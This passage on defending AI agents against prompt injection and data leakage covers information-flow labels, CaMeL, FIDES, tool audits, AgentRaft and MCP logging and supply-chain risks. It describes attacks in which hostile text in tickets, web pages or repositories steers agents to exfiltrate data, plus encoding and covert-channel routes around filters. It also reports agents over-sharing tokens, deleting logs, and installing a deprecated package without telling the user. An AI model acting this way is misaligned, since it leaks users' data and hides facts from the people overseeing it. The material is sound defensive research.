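Better models lower the failure rate, but no test can show that it has reached zero. Software outside the model can apply a fixed rule to every tool call. In the forum example, a suitable rule was to block web fetches once the agent had read billing data. Information-flow control extends this idea to all of an agent's tools. The software labels each piece of data, keeps the label attached when the agent copies or combines data, and checks the labels before any data leaves. Dorothy Denning set out the underlying mathematics in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976).

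### How labels combine

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply the model to agents with two kinds of label. A secrecy label lists the people who may read the data. A trust label records whether an outsider could have written it. When an agent combines data $x$ and $y$ into a new text $z$, the labels of $z$ are

$$R_z = R_x \cap R_y, \qquad t_z = \min(t_x, t_y)$$

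where $R$ is the set of permitted readers and $t$ is 1 for trusted data and 0 for untrusted data. Only people who may read both inputs may read the result, and one untrusted input makes the result untrusted. Denning's term "lattice" means that any two labels have a single least restrictive label that respects both.

The software checks the labels before each tool call. Costa and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, describe two basic rules:

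- **Trusted action.** A call with real consequences, such as a payment, may go ahead only if no untrusted data influenced it.
- **Permitted flow.** Data may leave only if every recipient is among its permitted readers.

The permitted-flow rule alone prevents hostile text from making the agent send labelled data to an unauthorised reader, but the text can still manipulate the agent. If only the trusted-action rule applies, a user can still deliberately send data to someone outside the reader list.

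### One reply and one web fetch

A company could label the support agent's data as follows:

| Data | Who may read it | Trusted |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's ticket | The customer and support staff | No |
| The customer's invoices | The customer and support staff | Yes |
| Internal refund guidance | Support staff | Yes |
| Public forum page | Anyone | No |

Suppose the agent uses the ticket and the invoices to tell the customer that a discount has ended. The reply satisfies the permitted-flow rule because the customer is allowed to read both sources, but it fails the trusted-action rule because the ticket that prompted it is untrusted. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) requires tools that send data to satisfy only one of the two rules, so its policy allows the reply.

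The agent then tries to open a stranger's web page with an invoice amount in the address. The software blocks the call because the stranger may not read the invoice and untrusted text prompted the call. Labels also help with the address ending in 4820, which separate checks on each tool could not classify. Anyone may read the number if it came from the forum page, but only the customer and support staff may read it if it came from the invoice. The software needs a record of the number's source to distinguish these cases.

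### Why a model's context is hard to label

Software can follow a number through an ordinary program, from an invoice to a web address, because the code determines which outputs depend on which inputs. This is harder with a language model, where any word in the context can influence any word of the output. Kim and colleagues note that measuring this influence usually requires access to the model's internals, which most providers do not offer.

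The safe assumption is that everything the model writes depends on everything it has read. If the support agent reads the staff-only refund guidance, everything it writes afterward is also restricted to staff, so it can't send the customer even an apology. Likewise, after it reads a single customer note, all its later decisions are treated as untrusted.

Costa and colleagues measured how much this assumption reduces task completion on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and a set of planted attacks. A basic agent using GPT-4o completed 93.3% of the Slack tasks without checks and 20.0% with them. They also describe a less restrictive method by Siddiqui and colleagues, which identifies the messages that influenced an answer and regenerates the answer from those messages alone.

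Most recent designs instead keep untrusted text out of the main model's context. They build on a pattern Willison proposed in 2023, in which a planning model chooses the tool calls and a second, quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools.

### CaMeL

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) turns that pattern into a system that runs code. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain how it works:

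1. The planning model sees the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a short Python program containing the necessary tool calls.
2. An interpreter runs the program and stores each tool's output in a variable, which the planning model never reads.
3. If the task requires someone to read or summarise the output, the program passes it to the quarantined model.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks these permissions before every tool call.

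Suppose a user asks the agent to summarise some meeting notes and send the summary to a colleague. A hostile sentence in the notes could distort the summary, but it could not add a second email, because the planning model wrote the program before the agent opened the notes. The permissions add separate protection. For instance, they block an email that contains private data if the recipient is not allowed to read that data.

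Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among small teams of agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% when every agent ran it. They set no data permissions in these tests, so the improvement came entirely from keeping untrusted text away from the planner.

CaMeL lowered the completion rate on AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks, by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. One difficulty is that the planner has to write code for tool output it has never seen, so developers must describe the format of that output in advance.

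CaMeL's measured benefit was small for the strongest models. Without it, no attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 and only 1.5% succeeded against Fable 5. *APPA* (2026) leaves AgentDojo out of its evaluation because frontier models already resist the benchmark's standard attacks. The benchmark therefore cannot show how much CaMeL would help a strong model against attackers who adapt.

CaMeL's guarantee also failed when one agent gave work to another. In one test, a coordinating agent copied text from a database into its instructions to a notification agent. The notification agent's planner treated the text as a trusted request and emailed job applicants' details to an outsider. An extended version, multi-CaMeL, passes instructions and data between agents separately. It stopped every attack in the benchmark and lowered completion by a further 3.2 points on average. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026)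 reports other holes in CaMeL's defences and finds that developers must relax those defences to make some kinds of task possible.

### FIDES

FIDES, a system by Costa and colleagues, lets the planner see more. FIDES hides a value in a variable only if reading that value would make the context's label more restrictive. For an email, the planner might see a trusted date but only a placeholder for the body. The planner can open the placeholder, but then the context becomes untrusted and the software blocks many later calls. It can also have a quarantined model answer a limited question about the body, such as whether it contains a meeting request.

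In tests with GPT-4o and one of AgentDojo's strongest attacks, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic agent. FIDES with its checks turned off allowed 21, and with the checks on it allowed none. The basic agent also stopped every attack once it had the same checks, so the checks provided the security and the hidden variables mainly made the agent more useful. Completion rates without an attack were:

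| Tasks | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The basic agent did well on travel because the rules let many travel tools act on untrusted text as long as no confidential data leaked. GPT-4o often used the variables incorrectly. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, up from 41%, so some of the drop in task completion should disappear as models improve.

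### Prompt Flow Integrity

Kim and colleagues' system, Prompt Flow Integrity, splits the agent into a trusted half and an untrusted half with different credentials. The trusted half has the user's full access but receives untrusted data only as numbered placeholders. The untrusted half reads the data itself, using a token that grants access to little or nothing else. If untrusted data is about to enter a privileged call, the software pauses and alerts the user.

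Unlike an ordinary approval prompt, the alert shows where the data came from as well as where it is going. However, the system tracks whether data is trusted, not whether it is secret. If a user marks a payment file as trusted, the agent can email the card number in that file to an auditor without triggering an alert.

On an extended version of AgentDojo with GPT-4o, the share of tasks that attackers could compromise fell from 81.4% to zero. The completion rate fell from 81.4% to 61.9%, mostly because models handled the placeholders badly. Tasks also took 63% longer and used 91% more tokens.

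Kim and colleagues counted every alert as a blocked attack, although a real user might approve the call. The system produced 1.49 alerts per task, compared with 4.11 for an agent that asked about every call. At the lower rate, a support agent handling 2,000 tickets a day would generate almost 3,000 alerts.

### SAMOS

*Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows*, a master's thesis at Brown University (Ntousakis, 2026), describes SAMOS, which enforces its rules at a gateway outside the agent that every MCP call must pass through. A company can therefore add SAMOS without changing the model or the planner. Each tool has a "high" or "low" secrecy label for what it reads and another for where it writes, and the gateway tracks the secrecy level of the whole session.

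The thesis applies the method to a known attack on GitHub's MCP server. A stranger posts instructions in a public repository, and the agent reads them and tries to open a private one. The gateway blocks that attempt because the session has already read public material. The same server tool can open both kinds of repository, so a developer must either split it in two or have it label each result with its secrecy level. Ntousakis gives no completion rates, so it is unknown how much the gateway hinders ordinary work.

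Two levels, high and low, are too few for the support agent. If the company marks invoices as high and replies as low, the agent cannot explain a bill. If it marks replies as high too, the agent can explain the bill but can also send the customer internal refund guidance. The agent needs a label that names the customer on the ticket.

### Meta's Rule of Two

A company can limit what an agent may combine without tracking individual values. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published that October, lets an agent have at most two of these properties in one session unless a person or another reliable check supervises it:

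- it processes untrusted input;
- it can reach private data or sensitive systems;
- it can change something or communicate with the outside.

The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but the rule's last property also covers changes such as deleting a file. Meta presents the rule as a temporary measure until models can reliably detect and refuse injected text.

The support agent has all three properties, since it reads customers' messages, opens their invoices and sends replies. It cannot do its job without the messages, and without invoices it could answer only general questions, so the remaining option is to limit its communication. In Meta's email example, an agent complies with the rule if it can write only to trusted recipients. The support agent's reply tool writes only to the customer on the ticket, but this customer is a trusted recipient only if they may see everything in the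 agent's context. They may see their own invoices but not staff comments in the notes field. The company therefore has to restrict what the agent reads before it can usefully apply the rule.

Meta also lets an agent switch properties during a session, as long as the switch breaks the attacker's route. In the forum example, the agent could fetch linked pages first and then permanently lose web access, which would not require labels on individual values.

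The rule is easy to check because it depends on what the agent can do, not on where each value came from. For the same reason, it can require supervision of a session in which the agent never mixes private and untrusted data. Meta acknowledges that the rule does not cover agents' mistakes.

### Who writes the labels

Any of these systems can fail if a label is wrong. Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, object that hand-written specifications take a lot of work and are hard to keep up to date. A tool's description may also be incomplete. In their example, a tool described as only writing files also reports each file's size to a metrics system.

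One proposal is software that analyses a tool's code and lists its effects, such as writing files or using the network. Early tests on a real MCP server found effects that the developer had left unprotected. The method is harder to apply to tools that run on another company's servers, because the customer must verify that the server runs the analysed code.

Companies can derive many secrecy labels from records they already keep. Costa and colleagues inferred who may read an email from its sender and recipients, and a database row may already name the customer it belongs to. But if a file's permissions are too broad, a label copied from them will be too.

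Trust is harder to determine. In their tests, Kim and colleagues trusted all email from the user's company, the user's private files and every website ending in .gov or .edu. Hostile text from a stolen staff account or a student's web page could therefore carry a trusted label. Costa and colleagues avoided this uncertainty because they marked every field used by at least one AgentDojo attack as untrusted. Their result of zero shows that the checks work when the labels are right, but a company does not know in advance which fields attackers will use.

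The support agent's notes field mixes customers' words with staff comments, so the company has to label all of it as untrusted and readable by staff only. This stops the agent from quoting a customer's own complaint back to them. Storing the two kinds of text separately would solve this.

### Labels that spread

Labels become more restrictive as an agent works, and the basic rules never relax them. Computer scientists call this label creep. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated it in teams of agents, without running a language model. Labels spread less when agents could send messages directly instead of through agents that had no need to see the messages, and when only a few agents had the sensitive tools. Adding agents also reduced the spread, but the number of connections to monitor could grow with the square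 of the number of agents.

No arrangement solved the problem, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need declassification, a controlled step that relaxes a label. For the support agent, a small program could read the pricing rules and choose from a list of approved explanations, such as "your introductory discount has ended". The company could safely mark these explanations as readable by customers because the program cannot add anything from an internal file.

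Kolluri and colleagues let the user relax trust labels. If a harmless email contains ten jobs for the agent, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate calls. The researchers do not offer the same option for secrecy, because whether private data may leave depends heavily on the situation. They prefer to ask the user about each call that would send private data out.

Kolluri and colleagues also argue that earlier studies exaggerated how much flow control reduces task completion. Those studies found reductions of up to 30% on AgentDojo, but they compared agents that never asked for help with unprotected agents that could do anything without approval. A cautious company would have a person approve the unprotected agent's important actions. With this requirement and the model o3-mini, the basic agent needed approval 48.2 times in the tasks it completed, compared with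 32.4 times when it used labels and 18.8 times for FIDES. Their own agent, PRUDENTIA, has access to the rules while it plans. It completed 59.1% of tasks without any approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for the basic agent.

This is a good reply for companies that already review their agents' actions, but it does not help those whose agents run unsupervised, since these agents still complete fewer tasks. An agent can also look for a permitted way to continue after an action is blocked, which *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) calls controlled continuation. *APPA* tested two such methods. Removing one of them lowered task completion to 35.0% in one set of tasks, and removing the other lowered it to 56.5%, although no attacks succeeded in either case.

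### When untrusted text decides the next step

A planner that never reads untrusted text can handle "send my last three emails to Priya" but not "do what the last email asks", because the steps of the second task depend on what the email says. Costa and colleagues classified 43.8% of AgentDojo's banking tasks and 42.9% of its Slack tasks as depending on data in this way, but only 5% of its office tasks.

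The support agent has this problem with every ticket, because the customer's message determines what it should do. A quarantined model could read the message and choose one of four categories: invoice, refund, technical fault or other. The planner would then follow a fixed routine for that category and pass "other" to staff. A choice among $k$ options carries at most

$$\log_2 k$$

bits of information, which is 2 bits for four categories. Hostile text could make the agent look up an invoice unnecessarily, but it could not add a web fetch to a routine that has none. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this remaining influence "branch steering".

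The company gives up some flexibility in return. A customer who asks two questions at once may get an answer to only one, and unusual requests take longer because they go to staff. That may be acceptable for a support desk where most tickets concern a few subjects. An agent that follows written instructions from suppliers or clients would lose much more of its usefulness.

### Leaks through permitted routes

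Even correct labels don't prevent every leak, because an agent can reveal a secret through its choice of action without copying the secret anywhere. Suppose a program opens one public page on a site if an invoice is above £5,000 and a different one otherwise. Both addresses are public, but whoever runs the site learns whether the invoice is above £5,000. Fourteen such choices, each halving the remaining range, are enough to identify a whole number of pounds below £10,000, because $2^{14}$ is 16,384.

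FIDES does not prevent leaks of this kind. Costa and colleagues explain that the software would have to forbid almost any publicly visible call after the agent had read a secret. They accept the gap as a reasonable compromise, which web browsers also make. An attacker would need considerable control over the plan to arrange 14 useful choices, and these designs make that control hard to get.

Over-exposure is a more ordinary problem. If an auditor may read the whole payment record, the permitted-flow rule lets the agent send all of it, including a card number the task does not require. A secrecy label records who may see a value but not whether the recipient needs it.

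Labels also give limited protection against inferences from combined data, although Lahjouji and Colaco recommend information-flow control to developers who can adopt only one advanced defence. In the expense report example, labelling the search history as readable only by the employee would keep it out of a message to the manager. Labels would not protect the customer in Norwich in the same way, because the sales team may read both the anonymous complaints and the list of customers who changed plans, so the ordinary rule also lets the team read the two together. Someone at the company would have to notice the danger and write an additional rule that makes the combination more secret than either part.

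### What companies can use

These designs were slow to reach commercial products. In May 2026, McKerchar reported in *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security company Sophos, that no production-grade version of CaMeL existed. None of the mainstream agent products McKerchar examined, including Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot Agent and Gemini CLI, had adopted CaMeL or the simpler two-model pattern. Vendors update these products often, so this may have changed by December. The autumn's research still consisted of benchmark tests and simulations, and Gregory and colleagues left measurements on real agents for future work.

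Companies with their own engineers can start from the code that Microsoft released for FIDES or that Kim and colleagues released for Prompt Flow Integrity. Most other companies must rely on simpler controls. Kolluri and colleagues note that GitHub Copilot Chat in Microsoft's Visual Studio Code runs read-only tool calls automatically and asks for approval before running any others. That setting does not track data between tools, so it would not stop a leak through a call classed as read-only.

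McKerchar recommends tools with fixed formats, which prevent the agent from writing its own web addresses, and network filters that recognise known credentials. Such a filter stores a fingerprint of each credential and allows the credential to be sent only to the service it belongs to. This is a narrow form of information-flow control that works with existing network equipment. It would stop an agent from sending a database password to a stranger, but an agent could get past it by encoding the password first. It also does not protect invoice amounts or customers' names.

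## The case for auditing the tools together

Labels and network filters protect only the routes that somebody has thought of. If a company does not know that customers' words end up in the notes field, it will not label that field as untrusted. A collective audit looks for such oversights by examining all of an agent's tools, and the routes data can take between them, as one system.

### The procedure

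An audit can follow six steps:

1. List every tool the agent can call, with its supplier, its version, and the credential and account it uses.
2. Mark each tool as an entry point, a private source, an exit or a combination of these.
3. Draw a line from every private source to every exit, then add the entry points through which injected text could trigger each transfer.
4. Plant marker data in each private source. Markers are invented values that exist nowhere else, so anyone who finds one in an outgoing message knows where it came from. Run ordinary requests and simulated attacks in a test copy of the system, and search everything the agent sends.
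5. Decide which routes to cut by removing a tool, narrowing a credential or closing an exit.
6. Repeat the audit when the tools, their permissions or the data behind them change.

The first three steps need no access to the model, so a company can carry them out on paper before it connects anything.

### Auditing the support agent

For the support agent as first set up, the list might look like this:

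| Part | Account | Outsiders' text | Private data | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket | Support inbox | The customer's message | None | None |
| CRM lookup | Read-only CRM account | Notes field | Customer records and staff comments | None |
| Billing query | Read-only database role | None expected | Invoices, payments and discounts | None |
| Document search | Support staff's file permissions | None expected | Internal guidance | None |
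| Reply | Support mailbox | None | None | Message text and image addresses |

This gives the 12 routes counted earlier. The entries marked "none expected" need checking, because permissions do not record who wrote the data. Suppose the billing tables include the reference that customers type when paying by bank transfer. That field is a third entry point, which raises the number of routes to $3 \times 3 \times 2 = 18$. An auditor can find such fields by reading a few rows from each table and asking who could have typed each value.

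For the tests, the company invents two customers. It gives the first an open ticket and the second an invoice with an unusual discount of 37.5%. It also adds an unflattering staff comment to the first customer's record and a made-up refund code to an internal file. The discount, the comment and the code are markers that should not appear in a reply to the first customer. The discount is a better marker than a random string because a reviewer can still recognise it if the agent rewrites it as "three-eighths off".

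Tests can miss a route that leaks only occasionally. With 150 independent runs, the company has a 95% chance of catching a route that leaks 2% of the time, but only a 14% chance of catching one that leaks once in 1,000 runs. Testing all six pairs of source and exit this thoroughly takes 900 runs. Finding no leaks is therefore a poor reason to keep a route the agent does not need.

The company can then compare possible cuts:

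| Cut | Routes left | What the agent loses |
|---|---|---|
| Send replies without images | 6 | Pictures and diagrams |
| Hide the notes field | 6 | The history of earlier complaints |
| Search public pages only | 8 | Internal refund guidance |
| Remove the billing query | 8 | The ability to explain an invoice |

The easiest way to reduce the number of routes is to remove images, which SalesBleed already gave the company a reason to do. This also stops data from going directly to a stranger's server. The reply tool should reject links to other companies' sites as well, because a click on one can leak data in the same way. The six remaining routes can then carry data only to the customer on the ticket. Row limits on the billing tool don't change the number of routes, but they greatly reduce what each one can carry.

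### AgentRaft

Lin and colleagues automated much of this work in AgentRaft, a testing system they released in March 2026. It looks for over-exposure, the sending of data that the user did not intend to share and the task did not need. AgentRaft works in four stages:

1. It builds a graph of the functions that the agent's tools offer. Two functions are connected if the output of one could serve as the input of the other. The software first discards pairs with incompatible data types, and a language model then rejects pairs that make no sense together. A search lists every chain of calls from a private source to an exit.
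2. It writes test prompts for each chain. A prompt asks the agent to send some of the fields in a record, such as a payment's date and amount, and leaves out others, such as the card number.
3. It runs the prompts and tracks the data. Every field that the user did not ask for gets a label at the source, and later values derived from that field inherit the label.
4. Three language models vote on whether each labelled field that reached an exit was necessary. They receive European, Californian and Chinese privacy rules as guidance, and the majority decides.

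The vote is needed because a user may leave out something the task requires. For instance, someone who asks the agent to message a colleague may not mention the colleague's account number.

Lin and colleagues collected 6,675 tools from a public marketplace and used them to identify four common kinds of work: office collaboration, software development, social media and data analysis. They then built one agent for each kind, with 121 functions in total, and tested only these four agents, running them on GPT-5.1 with invented data.

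| Level | Over-exposed | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains of calls | 347 | 608 | 57.07% |
| Test prompts | 1,158 | 3,035 | 38.15% |
| Transmitted fields | 1,803 | 2,756 | 65.42% |

The three rates measure different things. AgentRaft ran about five prompts per chain and counted the chain if any of them led to over-exposure, so more prompts could only have raised the 57.07%. The 65.42% covers only prompts in which the agent sent too much, so it does not mean that two-thirds of everything the agents sent was excessive. The per-prompt rate is the best guide to how often a single request went wrong in these tests.

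The graph made testing much faster. On the office agent, AgentRaft found 93 of 94 over-exposing chains, or about 99%, within 150 prompts. Prompts written without the graph found 11 of them with the same panel of judges. The whole run took about half an hour, short enough to repeat after every change. However, the 94 chains are the ones AgentRaft had flagged in the larger test. The 99% therefore measures how quickly it can find those chains again and doesn't count any leak it missed both times.

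### How far to trust the AgentRaft rates

The panel of models was more reliable than any single model. The researchers checked 961 fields by hand and agreed with the panel on 934. On the office agent, the panel wrongly flagged 4 fields, compared with 32 to 42 for each model alone. But the sample came only from prompts in which the panel had already found over-exposure, so the researchers could not find prompts that it had wrongly cleared.

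Necessity is also partly a matter of opinion. In one example from the panel's instructions, a user asks the agent to email the total cost of an order to a tax address, and the agent attaches the full invoice. The instructions classify the attachment as a violation, but a tax adviser may well need the invoice to support the total. A company that used AgentRaft would have to replace such examples with its own rules about what information each recipient needs.

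Some of the over-exposed data never left the system, because all seven exits of the data-analysis agent write to files, charts, dashboards or a database. An unneeded card number in a local spreadsheet is a risk, especially if many people can open the file, but it is less serious than the same number in an email to an auditor. The test prompts also spelled out each step for the agent, which ordinary users rarely do.

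Lin and colleagues found over-exposure in two commercial products. A user asked the email assistant Shortwave to send a collaborator a workspace ID from a setup email, and the message it sent also contained access tokens. Pokee, another assistant, shared a user's phone number and email address along with the Zoom account ID that the user had asked it to send. Over-exposure therefore happens outside the laboratory, though two cases are too few to tell how often. The researchers could not test commercial agents systematically because vendors do not expose the internal records that AgentRaft needs.

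For an audit, a missing connection in the graph is worse than a false one, because every route that depends on the missing connection goes untested. AgentRaft missed 20 of 321 real connections, or about 6%. If such misses were independent, the graph would contain only about 82% of the chains of three connections. AgentRaft also ignores any chain that uses the same function twice, but an audit for injected text has to include such chains. The full route in the forum example, for instance, uses the web-fetch tool twice.

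### Checking code and tool descriptions

Some audit tools look for leaks without giving the agent any tasks. Static analysis reads a program's code and traces where its data could go. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally*, applied it to 10,655 MCP servers in five programming languages and flagged 1,317 of them, or 12.4%. A server could break several rules:

| Finding | Servers |
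|---|---|
| Credentials printed or logged in plain text | 1,110 |
| Personal data printed or logged in plain text | 628 |
| Credentials written into the code | 293 |
| Sensitive data sent to an external exit | 43 |
| Sensitive files read | 18 |
| Contents of sensitive files sent to an external exit | 10 |

The researchers inspected 200 of the flagged servers and confirmed leaks in 192. They also report seeing no missed leaks, but inspecting flagged servers cannot reveal leaks in the servers that passed. Some of the findings are also debatable. In one case study, a server sends its key for a search service in the header of a web request, which is a normal way to authenticate with such a service.

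The analysis examines each server alone, so it cannot find leaks that arise between tools. It still helps in marking the tools, because it finds data leaving through logs, an exit few people would list. If a billing server writes whole invoices to a log, anyone who can read the log can read the invoices, whatever limits apply to the agent.

Invariant Labs (2025), the research division of the security company Snyk, introduced toxic flow analysis that July as a method for auditing combinations of tools. It draws a graph of the sequences in which an agent could use its tools, marks each tool by how trustworthy its content is, how sensitive its data is and whether it can send data out, and then scores the dangerous sequences. Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference* defines a data-leak flow by the same three elements as Willison's lethal trifecta.

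The number of routes grows only with the cube of the number of tools, so an audit of 20 tools has at most $20^3 = 8{,}000$ routes to check, and a computer can list them instantly. Invariant Labs argues that an audit must consider every possible combination of tools, which would mean more than a million combinations for the same 20 tools.

Snyk now offers the method in a standalone scanner. According to Snyk's *Agent Scan*, the scanner finds the agents and MCP servers on a machine, connects to the servers and retrieves the names and descriptions of their tools. It has to start locally installed servers to do this, so Snyk recommends scanning unfamiliar ones in a sandbox. The scanner does not store the contents of tool calls. For the support agent, it would probably recognise the CRM lookup as a private source but could easily miss that the tool is also an entry point, because a description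 such as "look up a customer" does not show who wrote the notes.

Thoughtworks' *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (November 2025) rated the technique "Assess" and described it as still in its early stages. Invariant Labs published no detection rates with the first version, so a company should treat a scan as a first draft of its map and correct the markings by hand.

### Recording where each value came from

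Tests before launch cannot cover everything customers will write, so the company also needs to audit the agent while it works. An ordinary log of tool calls is a weak basis for this. In the forum example, the log would show the billing query and the later request for an address ending in 4820, but not whether the number came from the invoice or the ticket. If the agent had encoded the invoice amount, searching the log for that amount would find nothing.

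The MCP standard leaves detailed logging to developers, and many servers log nothing or only minimal operating data, according to *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency. The agency recommends recording every call with its exact parameters, the identities involved and, where feasible, a hash of the result. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if the data changes. A company can use it to prove that nobody has altered a stored invoice, but not to find out whether an amount from that invoice later appeared in a web address. For that, the company has to keep the result itself or record the origin of each value when the agent uses it.

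A useful record would therefore contain:

| Item | What an investigator can learn |
|---|---|
| Session and order of calls | What the agent had already read |
| Server, tool and version | Whether the company had tested this code |
| User, agent and credential | Whose permissions applied |
| Exact arguments and recipient | What left and where it went |
| Origin of each argument | Which earlier result supplied the value |
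| Approval or refusal | Who allowed the call, and what they saw |

AgentRaft's tracking shows how software can trace where a call's arguments came from. It compares them with the fields that earlier calls returned, looking for exact copies and for values whose meaning derives from those fields. This can catch a paraphrase, but it is a judgement and may be wrong. It would be safer to assume that each argument depends on everything in the agent's context, but that would mark nearly every reply as suspect.

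If the log records where data came from, software can alert staff whenever that data reaches someone who is not allowed to read its source. Information-flow control makes the same comparison before a call, so a company can test its labels on the log before using them to block calls.

Detailed logs create their own risks because a log with exact parameters collects the same kinds of credentials and personal data that Yan and colleagues found in so many servers' logs. The company should replace known secrets with placeholders, limit who can read the log and include it in the audit as a private source. It should also prevent the agent from changing the log. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) gives the example of an insider who asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up" the firewall logs. The agent has permission to do both, so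 it deletes the evidence.

### Why an audit expires

An audit describes the tools as they were on the day of the test, and that description can quickly become wrong. The security company Corelight tracked an MCP server that an administrator had set to run one fixed release. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* reports that the server ran with 15 different sets of supporting packages over five weeks, although nobody had changed its settings. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including one that handled encryption.

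The setting fixed the version of the server but not the versions of the packages it relied on. The program that launched the server ignored the project's list of exact versions and downloaded the current ones each time it rebuilt the installation. Corelight then reviewed 35 servers and found that the recommended installation of 23 could bring in new packages this way. At the rate Corelight observed, a company that audited every three months would test one set of packages out of about 39.

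Most package updates do not create a new route for data, so a full audit after each one would be a waste. But an attacker who takes over a package can act with the server's credentials, and the change may last only minutes or hours. To prevent unplanned updates, Corelight installed five servers from lists of exact package versions and turned off update checks. None of their packages changed over two weeks and 457 starts. But fixed packages also miss security updates. When Corelight froze one server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions available that day. A company that freezes its servers therefore needs someone to review and update their packages.

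The other study concerns tools that the company never chose. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* reports that researchers at Glow Labs read transcripts of AI coding sessions in which an agent had installed or suggested an abandoned MCP server. In 98% of those sessions, the agent appeared to have taken the server's name from its training data. In one session, the agent looked the package up, received a notice that it was deprecated, installed it anyway and did not tell the user. Because Glow Labs selected only sessions with an abandoned server, the 98% does not show how often agents make this mistake. The packages have been downloaded more than 17.3 million times since July 2025.

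One of the abandoned servers controls a web browser and has a flaw that lets injected text run any command on the machine. An auditor would have marked the server as an entry point and an exit. The flaw also makes it a private source, because a command can read local files. Glow Labs knew of no attacks that had used the flaw, but the maintainers said they would not fix it.

A supplier can also change a tool deliberately. The NSA warns that an approved server can often gain new abilities or access to more data without another approval. It cites a demonstration in which a malicious server showed a harmless description when the user installed it and switched to a hostile one after its second use. The agent then leaked the user's WhatsApp messages. An audit on installation day would have found nothing wrong. Snyk's scanner can warn that a description has changed, but only if someone runs it again.

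New routes for leaks can appear even when no software changes, for example when support staff start saving customers' attachments in a folder that the agent searches. A sensible schedule would be to compare tools, versions and descriptions automatically every day, and to repeat the marker tests whenever a tool, permission or data field changes.

### What official guidance asks for

The Australian Signals Directorate wrote its guidance with the NSA and four other agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. It asks companies to keep a registry of third-party components, allow only approved tools and versions, and record tool use in a form that people can read. It also says that agents should show where the key parts of their answers came from. It asks operators to monitor everything an agent does, including its internal steps, and to keep the logs where agents cannot write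 to them. The agencies acknowledge that such logs are large and repetitive, which makes it hard to find what matters.

Several of these requests correspond to steps in a collective audit. The registry serves as the list of tools. The guidance also recommends controls at every point where information enters or leaves, and system-theoretic analysis, which looks for failures in how parts interact. The NSA's separate guidance on MCP is more specific about combining tools. It suggests grouping tools by the sensitivity of their data, so that tools for public data are kept apart from those that reach health or financial records. It also advises companies to inspect each tool's output before another tool receives it, but warns that products for doing this are still immature.

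OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used security advice, has a similar concern. According to Rubinlake's *Toxic Flow Analysis for AI*, OWASP warns that risk rises when outside MCP servers and privileged internal tools share one agent's context, because a response from an untrusted tool can trigger a trusted one. It recommends enforcing limits outside the model. The joint guidance refers companies planning an agent's defenses to OWASP's list of risks.

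The six agencies also give stricter advice, which is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would rule out the support agent, which reads customers' payment histories. Many companies will not accept that restriction, but it shows how little confidence the agencies have in the controls they recommend.

### Too many routes and too few owners

One fair objection to auditing the tools together is that the number of routes grows quickly. An agent with ten entry points, ten private sources and ten exits has 1,000 routes. Mapping them is easy, because someone only has to mark those 30 points and software can combine them. Testing takes longer, because 150 runs for each of the 100 pairs of source and exit comes to 15,000 runs, or about two days at AgentRaft's speed. That is feasible before a launch but too slow for every small update, so after an update the company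 would have to retest only the affected pairs.

An audit can also produce more findings than anyone has time to fix. AgentRaft flagged 347 chains in four agents, but those agents had only 24 exits, an average of at least 14 flagged chains per exit. A single fix at an exit can therefore deal with many findings. A company can start with exits that reach outsiders and leave exits to local files until later. Lin and colleagues suggest filtering out unneeded fields at the exit, or using narrower tools that return fewer fields.

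Ownership is a harder problem. Nadav Claude Cohen of Glow Labs listed four parties who could deal with the abandoned servers, and most of them have little reason or ability to act:

- The makers of coding agents could refuse to install the servers, but this works only if all of them do so.
- The makers of the models could update what the models know, at great expense.
- The packages' owners could repair the flaws, but they have stopped maintaining the code.
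- Security companies could check each installation before it runs, which already works in many coding agents.

Those servers contain flaws that somebody could repair. But when a leak arises between two sound tools from different vendors, neither vendor has a defect to fix, and each can reasonably answer, as ServiceNow did about its cooperating agents, that its product behaves as intended. Only the company that connected the tools can see the leak's whole route, so it should make one person responsible for the complete set, with the authority to disconnect any tool. That person will still depend on vendors for some information. Corelight told the maintainers or distributors of all 23 servers about the changing packages, and Help Net Security mentions two that responded with changes.

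Finally, an audit finds leaks but does not block them. Rubinlake warns that a graph of forbidden paths gives false assurance unless permissions, network restrictions and other controls enforce it. For the support agent, the finding about images protects nobody until someone changes the reply tool. Other routes, such as the one from the billing database to the text of a reply, have to stay open. On those routes the company needs to check calls as they happen, and it can use the audit to decide which ones.
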